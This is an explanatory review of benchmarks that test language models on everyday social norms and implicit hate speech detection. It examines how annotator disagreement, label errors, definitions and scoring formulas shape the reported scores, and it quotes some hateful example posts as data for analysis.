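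The reference labels add to the problem. They belong to the action in a rule, but the researchers describe the task as rating a situation. If the model saw "Punching a friend who stole from me", the correct answer could be "very bad" or "expected or OK", depending on whether the item came from the rule about injury or the one about revenge. Even with the right action in view, people often disagree about the exact step, as Forbes and colleagues' own judges and annotators did. (One caption in the paper describes the items as labelled with moral foundations. Naming the foundation would be a different task, and an ambiguous one, since a rule can involve several.)

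Models do much better on similar material when the scale is coarser, as GPT-4 did on Delphi's test set. The 31% is therefore poor evidence that models don't know everyday norms. But the higher scores may be inflated, because all three datasets are older than the models and may have been in their training data.

### Tracking the reasoning

The study mainly examined the reasoning that leads to a verdict. For each of the four steps, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and Kantian ethics, which judges them by duties. The theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between consecutive steps and stayed the same across all four steps in only 16% to 18% of answers.

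Changing theory between steps may not be a sign of erratic reasoning. The leading theory received an average of only 36 points, so small differences in scoring can change which theory comes first. Answers that kept one theory throughout were only 2 percentage points more accurate than answers that changed theory at every step, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers made models keep to one theory, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4%.

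Models may be less likely to change a judgement when challenged if their original answer was consistent. The researchers took 20 consistent and 20 inconsistent answers and tried to change the model's judgement on each with three kinds of argument, such as citing the opinion of famous ethicists. The models changed or modified their judgement in 68% of attempts for the consistent answers and 88% for the inconsistent ones. The researchers tested significance as if the 120 attempts were independent, but each answer appears three times, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.015 suggests. Three human annotators rated both kinds of answer about 81 out of 100 for coherence, and it remains unclear whether switching theories is a fault.

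### Predicting the average rating

Researchers can ask a model what people think instead of asking it for the correct verdict. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 places or occasions to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Two years later, the researchers asked models to estimate each scenario's average rating and took the mean of five attempts.

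Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios, compared with 91% for GPT-5 and 82% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Strimling and colleagues also compared each model's average error with the distance between each participant's ratings and the group average. By this measure, GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the group average than the ratings of all 555 participants. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 was closer than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer than 96.0%.

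The comparison with individuals favours the models because participants gave their own opinion, while the models estimated the average. If half of the participants rate a behaviour 2 and the other half rate it 8, the average is 5, so every participant is off by 3 points and a model that answers 5 is exactly right. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that people rating appropriateness mostly report what society expects, so participants were in effect estimating the average too. This is plausible for belching in church, but less so for kissing at the cinema, where people's tastes differ. Asking participants to guess the average as well would show how much of the models' lead remains when both do the same task.

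When the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the model still beat 553 of the 555 participants. So the decimals gave it little advantage, but rounding doesn't remove the advantage of aiming for the middle.

Some of GPT-4.5's errors were large.

| Scenario | GPT-4.5's estimate | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
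| Reading in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Running at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 7.85 | 5.39 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that such errors may reflect a lack of lived experience. A simpler explanation is that the short descriptions are ambiguous. Someone reading in church may have a prayer book or a thriller, and someone running at a football game may be a player or a spectator. GPT-4.5 may have learned the norm but interpreted the description differently from most participants.

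This test measures norms by degree and for a particular population, unlike the three-way choice in TrustGPT. But an average hides disagreement. An average of 5 can mean that everyone finds a behaviour unremarkable or that people are bitterly divided over it, and the test doesn't penalise a model that can't tell these cases apart.

### Predicting how others react

A norm depends partly on what people do when someone breaks it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict these reactions, an ability they call second-order social reasoning. They selected 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101 in which someone broke a rule, and made sure that the rule applied to that person. For each situation, they asked how the person would feel and how three kinds of observer would react: family and close friends, looser contacts such as coworkers, and strangers.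 They also asked what each observer *should* do.

The human answers came from 871 American raters. Each rater judged three situations, and each situation had about six raters. They considered only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong, although every situation came with a rule that condemned it. A test that takes its answers directly from the rules would mark a model wrong for giving the raters' answer on the remaining situations.

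The raters expected people to hold back more as social distance increased. "Do nothing" made up 22% of expected reactions among close contacts, 38% among looser ones and 60% among strangers, while confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the same groups. Rai and colleagues explain that strangers often lack the standing to intervene, and that telling off someone you don't know can itself break a norm.

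They compared these answers with those of six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. All six predicted too much punishment, mainly gossip and verbal confrontation. The three smaller models, whose weights are public, were the most extreme and overestimated gossip among looser contacts by up to 66%. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to confrontation, whereas the raters still preferred restraint. The models also rarely predicted that close relatives would feel shame or guilt about what the person had done. These feelings made up about 19% of the emotions that raters expected from close contacts, but only 4% to 11% of those the models predicted.

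The raters were also predicting reactions, and nobody observed how people actually react. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how strictly others enforce norms. If so, the models' predictions are even further from real behaviour than from the raters' answers.

The researchers also simplified the reactions to a yes-or-no question of whether the observer would impose any sanction. In one passage, the models' average F1 falls from 0.80 for close contacts to 0.70 for looser ones and 0.48 for strangers; in another, it is 0.69 for close contacts and 0.56 for looser ones. Both sets fall with social distance, which Rai and colleagues take as a sign that models are worse at understanding distant relationships.

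F1 tends to be lower when the positive answer is rarer, which explains part of this fall. Based on the raters' answers, sanctions make up at most 78% of reactions among close contacts and 40% among strangers. A program that always predicted a sanction would score roughly 0.88 for close contacts and 0.57 for strangers without using any information about relationships. The raw frequencies of gossip, confrontation and inaction are better evidence of a punitive bias.

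Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. In predicting strangers' reactions, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.96. Their F1 scores did not differ significantly, but Llama predicted reactions far too often, and Claude missed about a quarter of the cases where strangers would react.

### Comparing advice

Most of these tests score a verdict, a rating or a choice from a list, but people with a real problem usually want advice. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, discusses listeners' problems. In one, a woman keeps finding out that her boyfriend has been meeting an ex-girlfriend without mentioning it. She doesn't want to forbid the meetings, but the secrecy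 bothers her. The models got only the dilemma and a question such as "What should I do?", so nothing in the prompt suggested a test.

One language model then extracted the individual suggestions from each response and from the panel's discussion, noting whether the speaker advised for or against them. The panels made about eight suggestions per dilemma. Another model decided which suggestions from the two sides matched, meaning that they involved the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people. Kostiuk and colleagues calculated two scores from the matches:

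stated agreement = agreeing matches / (model's suggestions + panel's suggestions)

explicit agreement = agreeing matches / (agreeing matches + conflicting matches)

Explicit agreement covers only suggestions that both the model and the panel mention. If both mention confronting the boyfriend but only one recommends it, that is a conflicting match. Stated agreement also falls when either makes suggestions that the other doesn't.

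The final score is the average of the two. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, came first with 0.568. Gemma 3 27B (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) were statistically tied, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored 0.484. The much bigger Mistral Large 3 also scored lower than Mistral Small.

With the formula as printed, a model that made exactly the same eight suggestions as the panel would have a stated agreement of 8/16 = 0.5 and a final score of only 0.75, so the best model's score of 0.568 doesn't mean that it agreed with the panel 57% of the time. To judge how good 0.568 is, a reader would need to know what a second panel of Danes would score.

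The formula also favors shorter lists of suggestions. If a model makes six suggestions and four agree with the panel's eight, its stated agreement is 4/14 = 0.29. A model that makes sixteen suggestions, five of which agree, gets 5/24 = 0.21, even though it matches more of the panel's suggestions. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Mistral Small gave shorter, vaguer advice ("you could consider"), while Mistral Large tended to write long lists of instructions. Mistral Small may have scored higher because its style resembles a radio conversation rather than because it knows Danish norms better.

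The panel is also an unusual source of correct answers, because the producers choose dilemmas that make good entertainment and the guests, many of them celebrities, may avoid unpopular opinions on air. Gemma 3 27B both decided which suggestions matched and was one of the models under test. Kostiuk and colleagues had people check the individual steps, but they did not test whether the final scores agree with human judgements of how well advice fits Danish norms.

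## Whose judgement supplies the correct answer

Every benchmark relies on the judgement of people such as radio guests, Reddit users or paid annotators. They often disagree, so a model's score depends partly on how researchers turn their differing judgements into a single correct answer.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements come from mistakes. An annotator misses the sarcasm in a tweet or clicks the wrong button, and would change the answer if someone pointed this out. A model that contradicts a mistaken label is right, so researchers should correct the label. Voting also reduces these mistakes. If three workers each mislabel 20% of posts, independently of one another, their majority label is wrong on only about 10%.

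Other disagreements arise because a post leaves out something the annotators need to know, so each of them guesses. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found that models' least confident errors often involved one-word fragments of video game chat, such as "noob" and "bot". "Bot" can mock a clumsy player or describe a computer-controlled one. The rest of the conversation would usually show which is meant. Without it, "can't tell" is the best answer, and a test that doesn't allow that answer rewards lucky guesses.

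People can also disagree about values. Two readers may know who wrote "Where is white history month?" and why, and still disagree about whether it is racist. More context won't produce a correct answer, and more annotators will only show how many people take each side. If researchers treat the majority's answer as correct, the score measures how often a model agrees with the majority.

Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out contested posts. In the dataset Measuring Hate Speech, annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, kept only the comments for which either "yes" or "no" received more than half of the answers. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the score then doesn't measure how well a model handles the hardest cases.

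### Doubtful labels in Latent Hatred

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* reports an error analysis that found what the paper calls a substantial number of doubtful labels, but gives no count. One tweet reads "Berlin is the new Jerusalem: more and more Israeli Jews moving to Germany", followed by a hashtag and part of a link. The annotators labelled it as hate, in the stereotypes category, but it seems only to report a trend.

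This looks like a mistake, but missing context could also explain it. The linked article or the hashtag, #swrm, might be hostile. The researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for background, and its tentative answer was that the hashtag referred to the German broadcaster Südwestrundfunk, usually abbreviated SWR. If #swrm were instead a hate group's slogan, an annotator who recognised it would have good reason to read the tweet differently.

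"Fight me, communists" also counts as hate in the dataset, and the paper treats it as a plain case of explicit hate. But political belief isn't usually a protected characteristic, so the label is questionable under the definition the annotators were meant to apply.

The six category labels cause further trouble because each tweet gets only one. A tweet urging "Aryan" men and women to rise up and fight for the white race is labelled white grievance, although incitement seems to fit better. A model that answers "incitement" is marked wrong even though its reading is reasonable.

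### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a test has two possible answers and that a share *e* of its labels is wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is *a* matches the label when both are right, which happens in a(1 − e) of cases. It also matches when both are wrong, in (1 − a)e of cases, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The measured accuracy is therefore

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

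If a model's true accuracy is 95% and 15% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 81.5%. In the table, the share of wrong labels stays the same and the model varies.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% |
| 95% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

If 15% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model can't score above 85%. Differences between models also shrink, so a true lead of 15 percentage points shows up as 10.5. A model that is right on 95% of items disagrees with the label on 18.5% of them, and on 14.25% of all items the model is right and the label is wrong. Anyone studying this model's apparent errors to learn what it fails to understand would therefore mostly be studying the annotators' errors.

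These figures are illustrative. In real data, annotators tend to mislabel the same kinds of post rather than make random errors, and a fine-tuned model can learn to repeat their mistakes. In the extreme case, a model that reproduces every label, including the 15% that are wrong, scores 100% and ranks above a model that is always right, which scores 85%.

Labelling errors can also lean in one direction. In *Latent Hatred*, nobody rechecked the tweets that crowd workers had labelled harmless, so a model that correctly flags a hateful one among them is marked as having raised a false alarm.

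### How annotators' beliefs affect their ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied how people's identities and beliefs affect what they consider toxic. In the study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swear words, for example "I don't get government benefits just for being white". The table shows how participants' attitudes correlated with how racist they rated these five posts.

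| Attitude | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.57 means racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in participants' average ratings. The result is partly circular, because the questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, some of the posts express these attitudes, and people seldom call a statement racist if they agree with it. But annotators bring the same attitudes to real datasets, so their prejudices can influence which posts they label as prejudiced.

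Participants' race made less difference to their ratings than their attitudes did. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Recruiting a racially mixed panel may therefore do little to balance the attitudes that most affect ratings.

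In the second study, which was closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Participants with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservative participants also found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. Such effects for African American English were barely detectable in the 15-post study, with correlations below 0.1.

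Sap and colleagues asked for personal impressions and gave no definition of racism or offensiveness. Labels may well vary less in datasets whose annotators follow detailed guidelines. Even so, the findings undermine the idea that differences between annotators are random noise that cancels out, because a panel with different attitudes would produce different labels.

The researchers also compared scores from Google's Perspective API with participants' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of the other participants. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only a hint that the tool's scores reflected the first group's view more closely.

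### How far the definition changes the verdict

A shared definition of hate speech should reduce disagreement, but datasets define it differently. Paschalides and colleagues compared the definitions behind four datasets. Under the definition for Dynamic, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, attacks on people for being men, white or heterosexual never count as hate speech. The definition for Measuring Hate Speech has no such exception and covers hostility based on anyone's innate characteristics. A constructed example such as "Men are worthless" is therefore hate speech only under the second definition.

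Paschalides and colleagues tested whether giving a model the relevant definition improves its agreement with the labels. They compared seven systems, most of them small models that pick an answer from a list. Across 28 combinations of system and dataset, agreement rose significantly in 8, fell significantly in 8 and showed no clear change in 12. For six of the systems, adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of answers. A small Qwen model changed its answer on 21% of the Dynamic texts, gaining agreement with the label on 7% and losing it on 14%. The comparison did not include the strongest models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which always received the definition.

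A fall in agreement with the annotators could mean that the model misread the definition, or that it followed the definition where the annotators did not. The researchers also wrote the definitions themselves, by paraphrasing each dataset's documentation. For one dataset with unpublished instructions, they borrowed the definition from an earlier project.

Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave nine models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, definitions from the wrong dataset. The models flagged too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, when the definitions covered only attacks on identity groups, and too many, by 9 to 13 points, when the definitions covered toxicity broadly. The models were responding to the definition, but their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate that the definition was wrong. One of the wrong definitions produced slightly higher accuracy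 than the right ones (82.6% against 82.0%).

The definition and the choice of model seem to affect accuracy about equally. Averaged over all five main datasets, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 82.6% across definitions and from 76.8% to 82.3% across models. The researchers conclude that the definition matters more, citing a spread of 17 points for definitions and 5 for models, but the 17 points come from one dataset where the effect was large.

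Mentioning implicit hate in the definition has mixed effects too. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 existing definitions into 14 elements and recombines them into prompts for three small, now dated models. One element is a sentence saying that hate speech can also use indirect or coded language. On HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases, adding this sentence raised Mistral's macro F1 from 76.9 to 80.7, lowered Llama 3's from 79.7 to 77.4 and left Flan-T5's unchanged. The sentence probably makes models more likely to flag posts. That would help Mistral, which missed much of the hate, and hurt Llama 3, which already raised too many false alarms.

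Models also have a default concept of hate speech. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how close the explanation was to a dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). *Which definition of hate speech* (Xiong, 2026), a bachelor's thesis on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, found that when given no definition, both models identified target groups well but classified almost all hostile speech as meeting a further criterion, dominance.

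Casanova and colleagues found that definitions, examples and automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors their models made without them, and only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. But they counted any disagreement with the label as an error, so a model that keeps its answer is right if the label is wrong. They repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce bias against identity groups, and most errors again persisted. That bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the labels could still be wrong for other reasons.

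### Fifty judgements of the same rule

Most rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 have labels from only one person. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) used 400 rules that had labels from 50 annotators each, taking 100 from each of the dataset's four sources. They obtained the annotators' demographic details from the dataset's creators and compared the annotators' answers with those of 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1.

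One hundred people annotated the 400 rules. All lived in the United States, 83 identified only as white and 2 only as Black. Fifty-six were women and 44 were men, 64 were under 40, 62 had a bachelor's degree and 64 had no children. Only 137 people worked on the whole dataset, so these figures give a good idea of whose judgements it contains.

Annotators and models both answered the question about anticipated agreement by choosing one of the dataset's five bands. For each demographic group, the researchers took the most common answer to each rule and counted how many bands away the model's answer was, from 0 to 4. A refusal counted as 4. They then averaged these distances over the rules.

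Nine of the 11 models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those aged 30 to 39. All 11 best matched people who had never married and people without children. For eight models, the closest income group earned $75,000 to $100,000, but for GPT-4o and two Gemini models it was the group earning less than $30,000. Six models were closer to women and five to men.

Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align with younger, wealthier adults. The pattern for age is fairly consistent, but a list of closest groups doesn't show how large the gaps are, and a group can come first by a hundredth of a step. The groups are also small. Only 15 annotators were in the $75,000 to $100,000 bracket, so about seven or eight of them would have judged any one rule, and one person could easily change the most common answer. The 11 results aren't independent, because the researchers compared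 every model with the same few people.

The wording of the prompt made a very large difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's distance from the annotators as a whole was between 1.66 and 1.92 steps with the basic prompt, depending on the source of the rules, and between 0.52 and 0.69 when the prompt explained the answer options in a table. Llama 3.1 8B's distance rose from about 0.8 to about 2.5 when the explanations appeared as plain text. The prompt therefore matters more than the choice of annotator group, unless the gaps between groups are much larger than one would expect.

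The annotators agreed with one another about as much as they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was −0.03), so the most common answer is a weak standard. If people differ mainly in how readily they assume that others agree with a rule, a model may match young annotators because it favours the same answer bands, not because it knows their norms.

The question was also about other people's opinions, so a model that matches young annotators estimates public agreement as they do, but it doesn't necessarily share their moral views.

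### Evidence from outside the United States

*Annotators with Attitudes* and the study of 400 rules used only American annotators, as did Strimling and colleagues' test of everyday norms and Rai and colleagues' study of how people react to violations. The Danish radio dilemmas are an exception, but they come from a single country. Researchers would need ratings of the same behaviour from several countries to find out whether a model knows local norms or applies American ones everywhere.

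*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) compared definitions of hate speech across cultures and domains and tested how three models responded to them. Llama 3 did better with more comprehensive definitions, while a Mistral model tended to do worse. The paper concludes that the models relied more on their own knowledge than on the definition in the prompt. One of its examples is "Real friends don't let their friends get infected with communism". Whether this is hate speech depends on whether the definition protects political beliefs, so a model that gives the same answer under every definition will be wrong under some of them.

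This seems to conflict with Casanova and colleagues' finding that models flag more posts under broad definitions than under narrow ones. Both findings can be true if a definition moves a model's verdicts part of the way from its default. A country whose rules differ sharply from that default would then get verdicts somewhere between the two. Newer models may follow definitions more closely, but neither study tested them.

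### Three remedies and their costs

Expert relabelling is the natural remedy for mistaken labels, and experts need only check a random sample to estimate the error rate. If they review 300 posts and find 45 wrong labels, the rate is about 15%, give or take 4 percentage points. Researchers can then estimate a model's true accuracy from its measured accuracy, if the errors are close to random. But experts cost more than crowd workers, and they also disagree with each other, as the agreement figures for *Latent Hatred* show. When a dispute is about values, relabelling only replaces the crowd's opinion with the experts'.

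Researchers can instead score models against the distribution of annotators' judgements, an approach that Sap and colleagues favour. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hateful. Model A estimates a 95% probability that an annotator would call it hateful, and model B estimates 60%. Both models match the majority label, but A's estimate is 35 percentage points too high, while B's is correct.

Scoring a model against the share of annotators who hold each view requires many annotators. Three people can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and even with 50 the margin of error is about 14 points when opinion is evenly split. Collecting 50 judgements on each of 400 rules takes 20,000 judgements, enough to cover more than 6,600 rules with three judgements each. The result also depends on whom the researchers recruit. In their second study, Sap and colleagues gave each post to two white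 conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants, which is a reasonable design but not a cross-section of the country. Annotators' prejudices also affect the scoring. If some annotators see nothing wrong with an anti-Black post because they agree with it, a model loses points for being more certain than the panel that the post is racist.

The third remedy is to adopt a written policy and ask whether the model applied it correctly. Annotators then need to understand the policy but not share its values, and their remaining disagreements point to mistakes or gaps in the text. This suits a platform that has to enforce its own rules. But somebody has to decide what the policy should be, and models can be sensitive to how it is presented. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that accuracy on hate was around five points higher when the policy was in an annotator-friendly format than in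 a structured one.

Breaking a policy into separate questions, such as whether a post targets a group and whether it is abusive, shows which criterion decided the verdict but doesn't reliably improve the verdict. When Paschalides and colleagues tried this on three datasets, results improved significantly in 6 of 30 comparisons and got worse in 11. On HateCheck, one model's recall fell from 0.76 to 0.17, because a single wrong "no" clears a hateful post. Without labels for the individual questions, nobody can tell which answers were wrong. The researchers therefore suggest having people label the same texts under several definitions, criterion by criterion, which would multiply the cost of annotation.

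### The case for and against majority labels

Majority labels are cheap, easy to compare across papers and good at removing occasional mistakes. Moderators also have to make a single decision about whether to remove a post, which a distribution of labels doesn't provide. For social norms, Galarnyk and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a norm is something most people in a group accept, so the majority's answer is the right one to predict.

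That argument doesn't carry over to hate speech. A post can demean a group even if most people think it doesn't, and the people it targets may be outvoted. In Sap and colleagues' larger group of participants, 13% were Black. If researchers drew panels of three at random from that group, Black annotators would be in the majority on fewer than 5% of the panels. This might have changed few labels in that study, since Black and white participants rated its posts similarly, but other posts may divide them more.

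Small panels also make the label unstable. If 40% of possible annotators consider a post hateful, a random panel of three will call it hateful by majority vote about 35% of the time. Two such panels would give the post different labels in 46% of cases, even if nobody made a mistake.

Majority labels are therefore defensible when most disagreements come from annotators' mistakes, but much less so when annotators differ about values. Researchers who already have the individual votes can at least report scores separately for unanimous and divided posts. A model that contradicts all three annotators has probably made an error, but one that contradicts a two-to-one vote may just be agreeing with the third annotator.

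## How well models detect implicit hate speech

Published tests of implicit hate detection lag behind the strongest models of late 2026. The main recent scores on Latent Hatred come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which researchers chose in 2025 largely for its speed and low cost, and from smaller fine-tuned models. The newest OpenAI models with results on related material are GPT-5, tested on Persian tweets, and GPT-5.1, tested on a sample of all tweets from one day. Paschalides and colleagues tested the newer GPT-6 Sol on whether texts met a supplied definition of hate speech, but didn't measure implicit hate separately. Today's best models may well score higher than those reported below, but wrong labels and the rarity of hate speech would still affect their scores.

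### Recent scores on Latent Hatred

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* compared two ways of using Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the zero-shot test, Gemini picked a label for each tweet from a list of the possible labels. In the second method, Gemini wrote a short background note about the tweet, and a small classifier trained on the dataset's labels used the tweet and the note to pick the label.

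The published F1 scores also show what kinds of error each system made. If *c* is the share of all tweets that a system correctly assigns to a class and *e* is its overall share of errors, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + e), so c = e × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

The share of tweets correctly labelled hate, the share correctly labelled "not hate" and the error rate e add up to 1. Gemini's F1 was 0.65 for hate and about 0.75 for "not hate", which gives 0.93e + 1.5e + e = 1, so e is about 29%. The last two columns are approximate figures calculated this way, using the 38% share of hateful tweets in the dataset.

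| System | Macro F1, two-way | Macro F1, six-way | Flagged, of 38 hateful tweets | Flagged, of 62 harmless tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, zero-shot | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27 | 18 |
| Trained classifier, tweet only | 0.72 | 0.51 | 24 | 13 |
| Trained classifier with Gemini's note | 0.75 | 0.53 | 26 | 12 |

Gemini flagged at least as many hateful tweets as the trained classifiers did. It scored lower because it also flagged more tweets that the annotators had labeled harmless.

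A trained classifier can avoid such disagreements by learning the annotators' habits from their labels, which a zero-shot model isn't trained on. Suppose the annotators usually labeled complaints about open borders as not hateful unless the tweet also named an ethnic group. A classifier could learn this rule from thousands of examples, even if nobody wrote it down.

Labelling habits probably matter even more in the six-way task, where Gemini scored 0.26, only half as much as the classifiers. Gemini was given only the category names, some of which are misleading. For example, a model that used "threat" in its ordinary sense might not apply it to a policy demand. The low score is therefore poor evidence that Gemini misunderstood the tweets.

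The same researchers got a different result on MAMI, a dataset of misogynous internet memes, where zero-shot Gemini had a macro F1 of 0.86, slightly ahead of the best trained classifier at 0.85. Perhaps the MAMI annotators' criteria for misogyny were closer to Gemini's. Gemini may also have benefited from having the images themselves, since the classifier was given only written descriptions of them.

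Gemini's background notes raised the classifier's score on Latent Hatred by 3 points but also caused new errors. With the notes, the classifier missed 158 hateful tweets it had caught without them, and wrongly flagged 187 harmless ones it had passed. One of the harmless tweets warned that becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement, ruins people's lives. The note explained what groypers believe, and the classifier seems to have attributed those beliefs to the writer.

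Cheremetiev and colleagues reached higher scores by fine-tuning embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The best of them, Jasper, had a macro F1 of 81.7 on Latent Hatred in 2025. The best system of 2021 would have scored about 76 on the same measure, though on a test set with a larger share of hateful posts. A gain of about 6 points is small given how much language models improved in those four years, and errors in the labels may partly explain it.

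One much worse result is hard to trust. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Its accuracy was 75.7% on Latent Hatred, compared with 91.9% on posts from Gab and Reddit and 93.2% on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They attribute the gap to the hate being implicit. But by their own count, 8,188 of their 34,183 Latent Hatred tweets were implicit hate, so labeling every tweet "not implicit hate" would be 76% accurate. Latent Hatred itself has only about 22,000 posts, which suggests that some tweets appeared more than once in their data, possibly with conflicting labels. Since much smaller models do far better in other studies, the low score probably comes from how the researchers prepared the data.

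### From one dataset to another

If a classifier has learned only patterns specific to one dataset, it should do badly on others. Cheremetiev and colleagues tested this on Latent Hatred, Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate. DynaHate consists largely of texts that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table shows macro F1 for NV-Embed, the largest embedding model they used, with 7 billion parameters.

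| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on Latent Hatred | Trained on Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 81.2 | – | 66.4 |
| Social Bias Frames | 87.0 | 77.0 | – |
| DynaHate | 90.4 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| ToxiGen | 86.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 |

On ToxiGen, NV-Embed did almost as well after training on another dataset as after training on ToxiGen. On the other three datasets, it lost between 10 and 20 points.

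Labelling habits explain only part of this loss. Social Bias Frames labels whether posts are offensive, a broader category than hate speech. Cheremetiev and colleagues also removed explicit hate from Latent Hatred, so a model trained on it saw few openly abusive posts before being tested on DynaHate, which contains many. A person who had studied only one set of guidelines would lose points for the same reasons.

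Testing models on a second dataset without retraining them reveals differences that don't show up on the first. An earlier method called LAHN, built on the 2019 model RoBERTa, scored 80.6 on Latent Hatred, less than a point behind NV-Embed. After the same training, it scored 49.5 on DynaHate, about the same as random guessing and 23 points behind NV-Embed.

Cheremetiev and colleagues also trained a classifier on NV-Embed's output without changing NV-Embed itself. Compared with full fine-tuning on Latent Hatred, this classifier scored only 1.4 points lower on that dataset, but 7 and 8 points lower on DynaHate and ToxiGen. NV-Embed must therefore have learned something about hostile language from fine-tuning that is useful beyond Latent Hatred. If it had learned only the annotators' quirks, fine-tuning should have helped most on the dataset they labeled.

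### Persian and other languages

*ParsHate*, the dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets, reports the largest gap between explicit and implicit hate. Fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 3 had an F1 of 84 on explicit hate, but on implicit hate Llama had 4.4 and Gemma 6.2, according to the results table (the text gives 3 and 6).

These F1 scores are hard to interpret because they depend on precision, which counts false alarms. A harmless tweet flagged as hateful is neither explicit nor implicit hate, and the paper doesn't explain how it divided false alarms between the two. Recall doesn't depend on false alarms, and it was 3.7% for Llama and 5.0% for Gemma. Only 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit, so the test set would have contained around 43 of them, and each model detected about two.

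The training set would have contained only about 170 implicitly hateful tweets, so the models had little chance to learn. The scoring also seems stricter than a simple test of detection. In 17% of its errors on implicit hate, Llama correctly labelled the tweet as hateful but got the target wrong or incomplete. If the recall figure counts these as misses, Llama detected hate in about a fifth of the implicitly hateful tweets.

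Llama did worst on cultural and historical references, which account for nearly half of the implicit hate. For example, it labelled as harmless a tweet that asks "what colour rope do you prefer, you British-bred mullahs?" A reader has to realise that the rope is for a hanging.

With no training examples, GPT-5 had an overall macro F1 of 68.0. Llama scored 79.0 with fine-tuning and 49.9 without it. Implicit tweets made up 22% of the hate GPT-5 missed and 31% of the hate Llama missed. *ParsHate* concludes that GPT-5 missed less of the implicit hate, but the percentages alone don't show this. If GPT-5 missed more hateful tweets overall, 22% of its misses could be as many tweets as 31% of Llama's.

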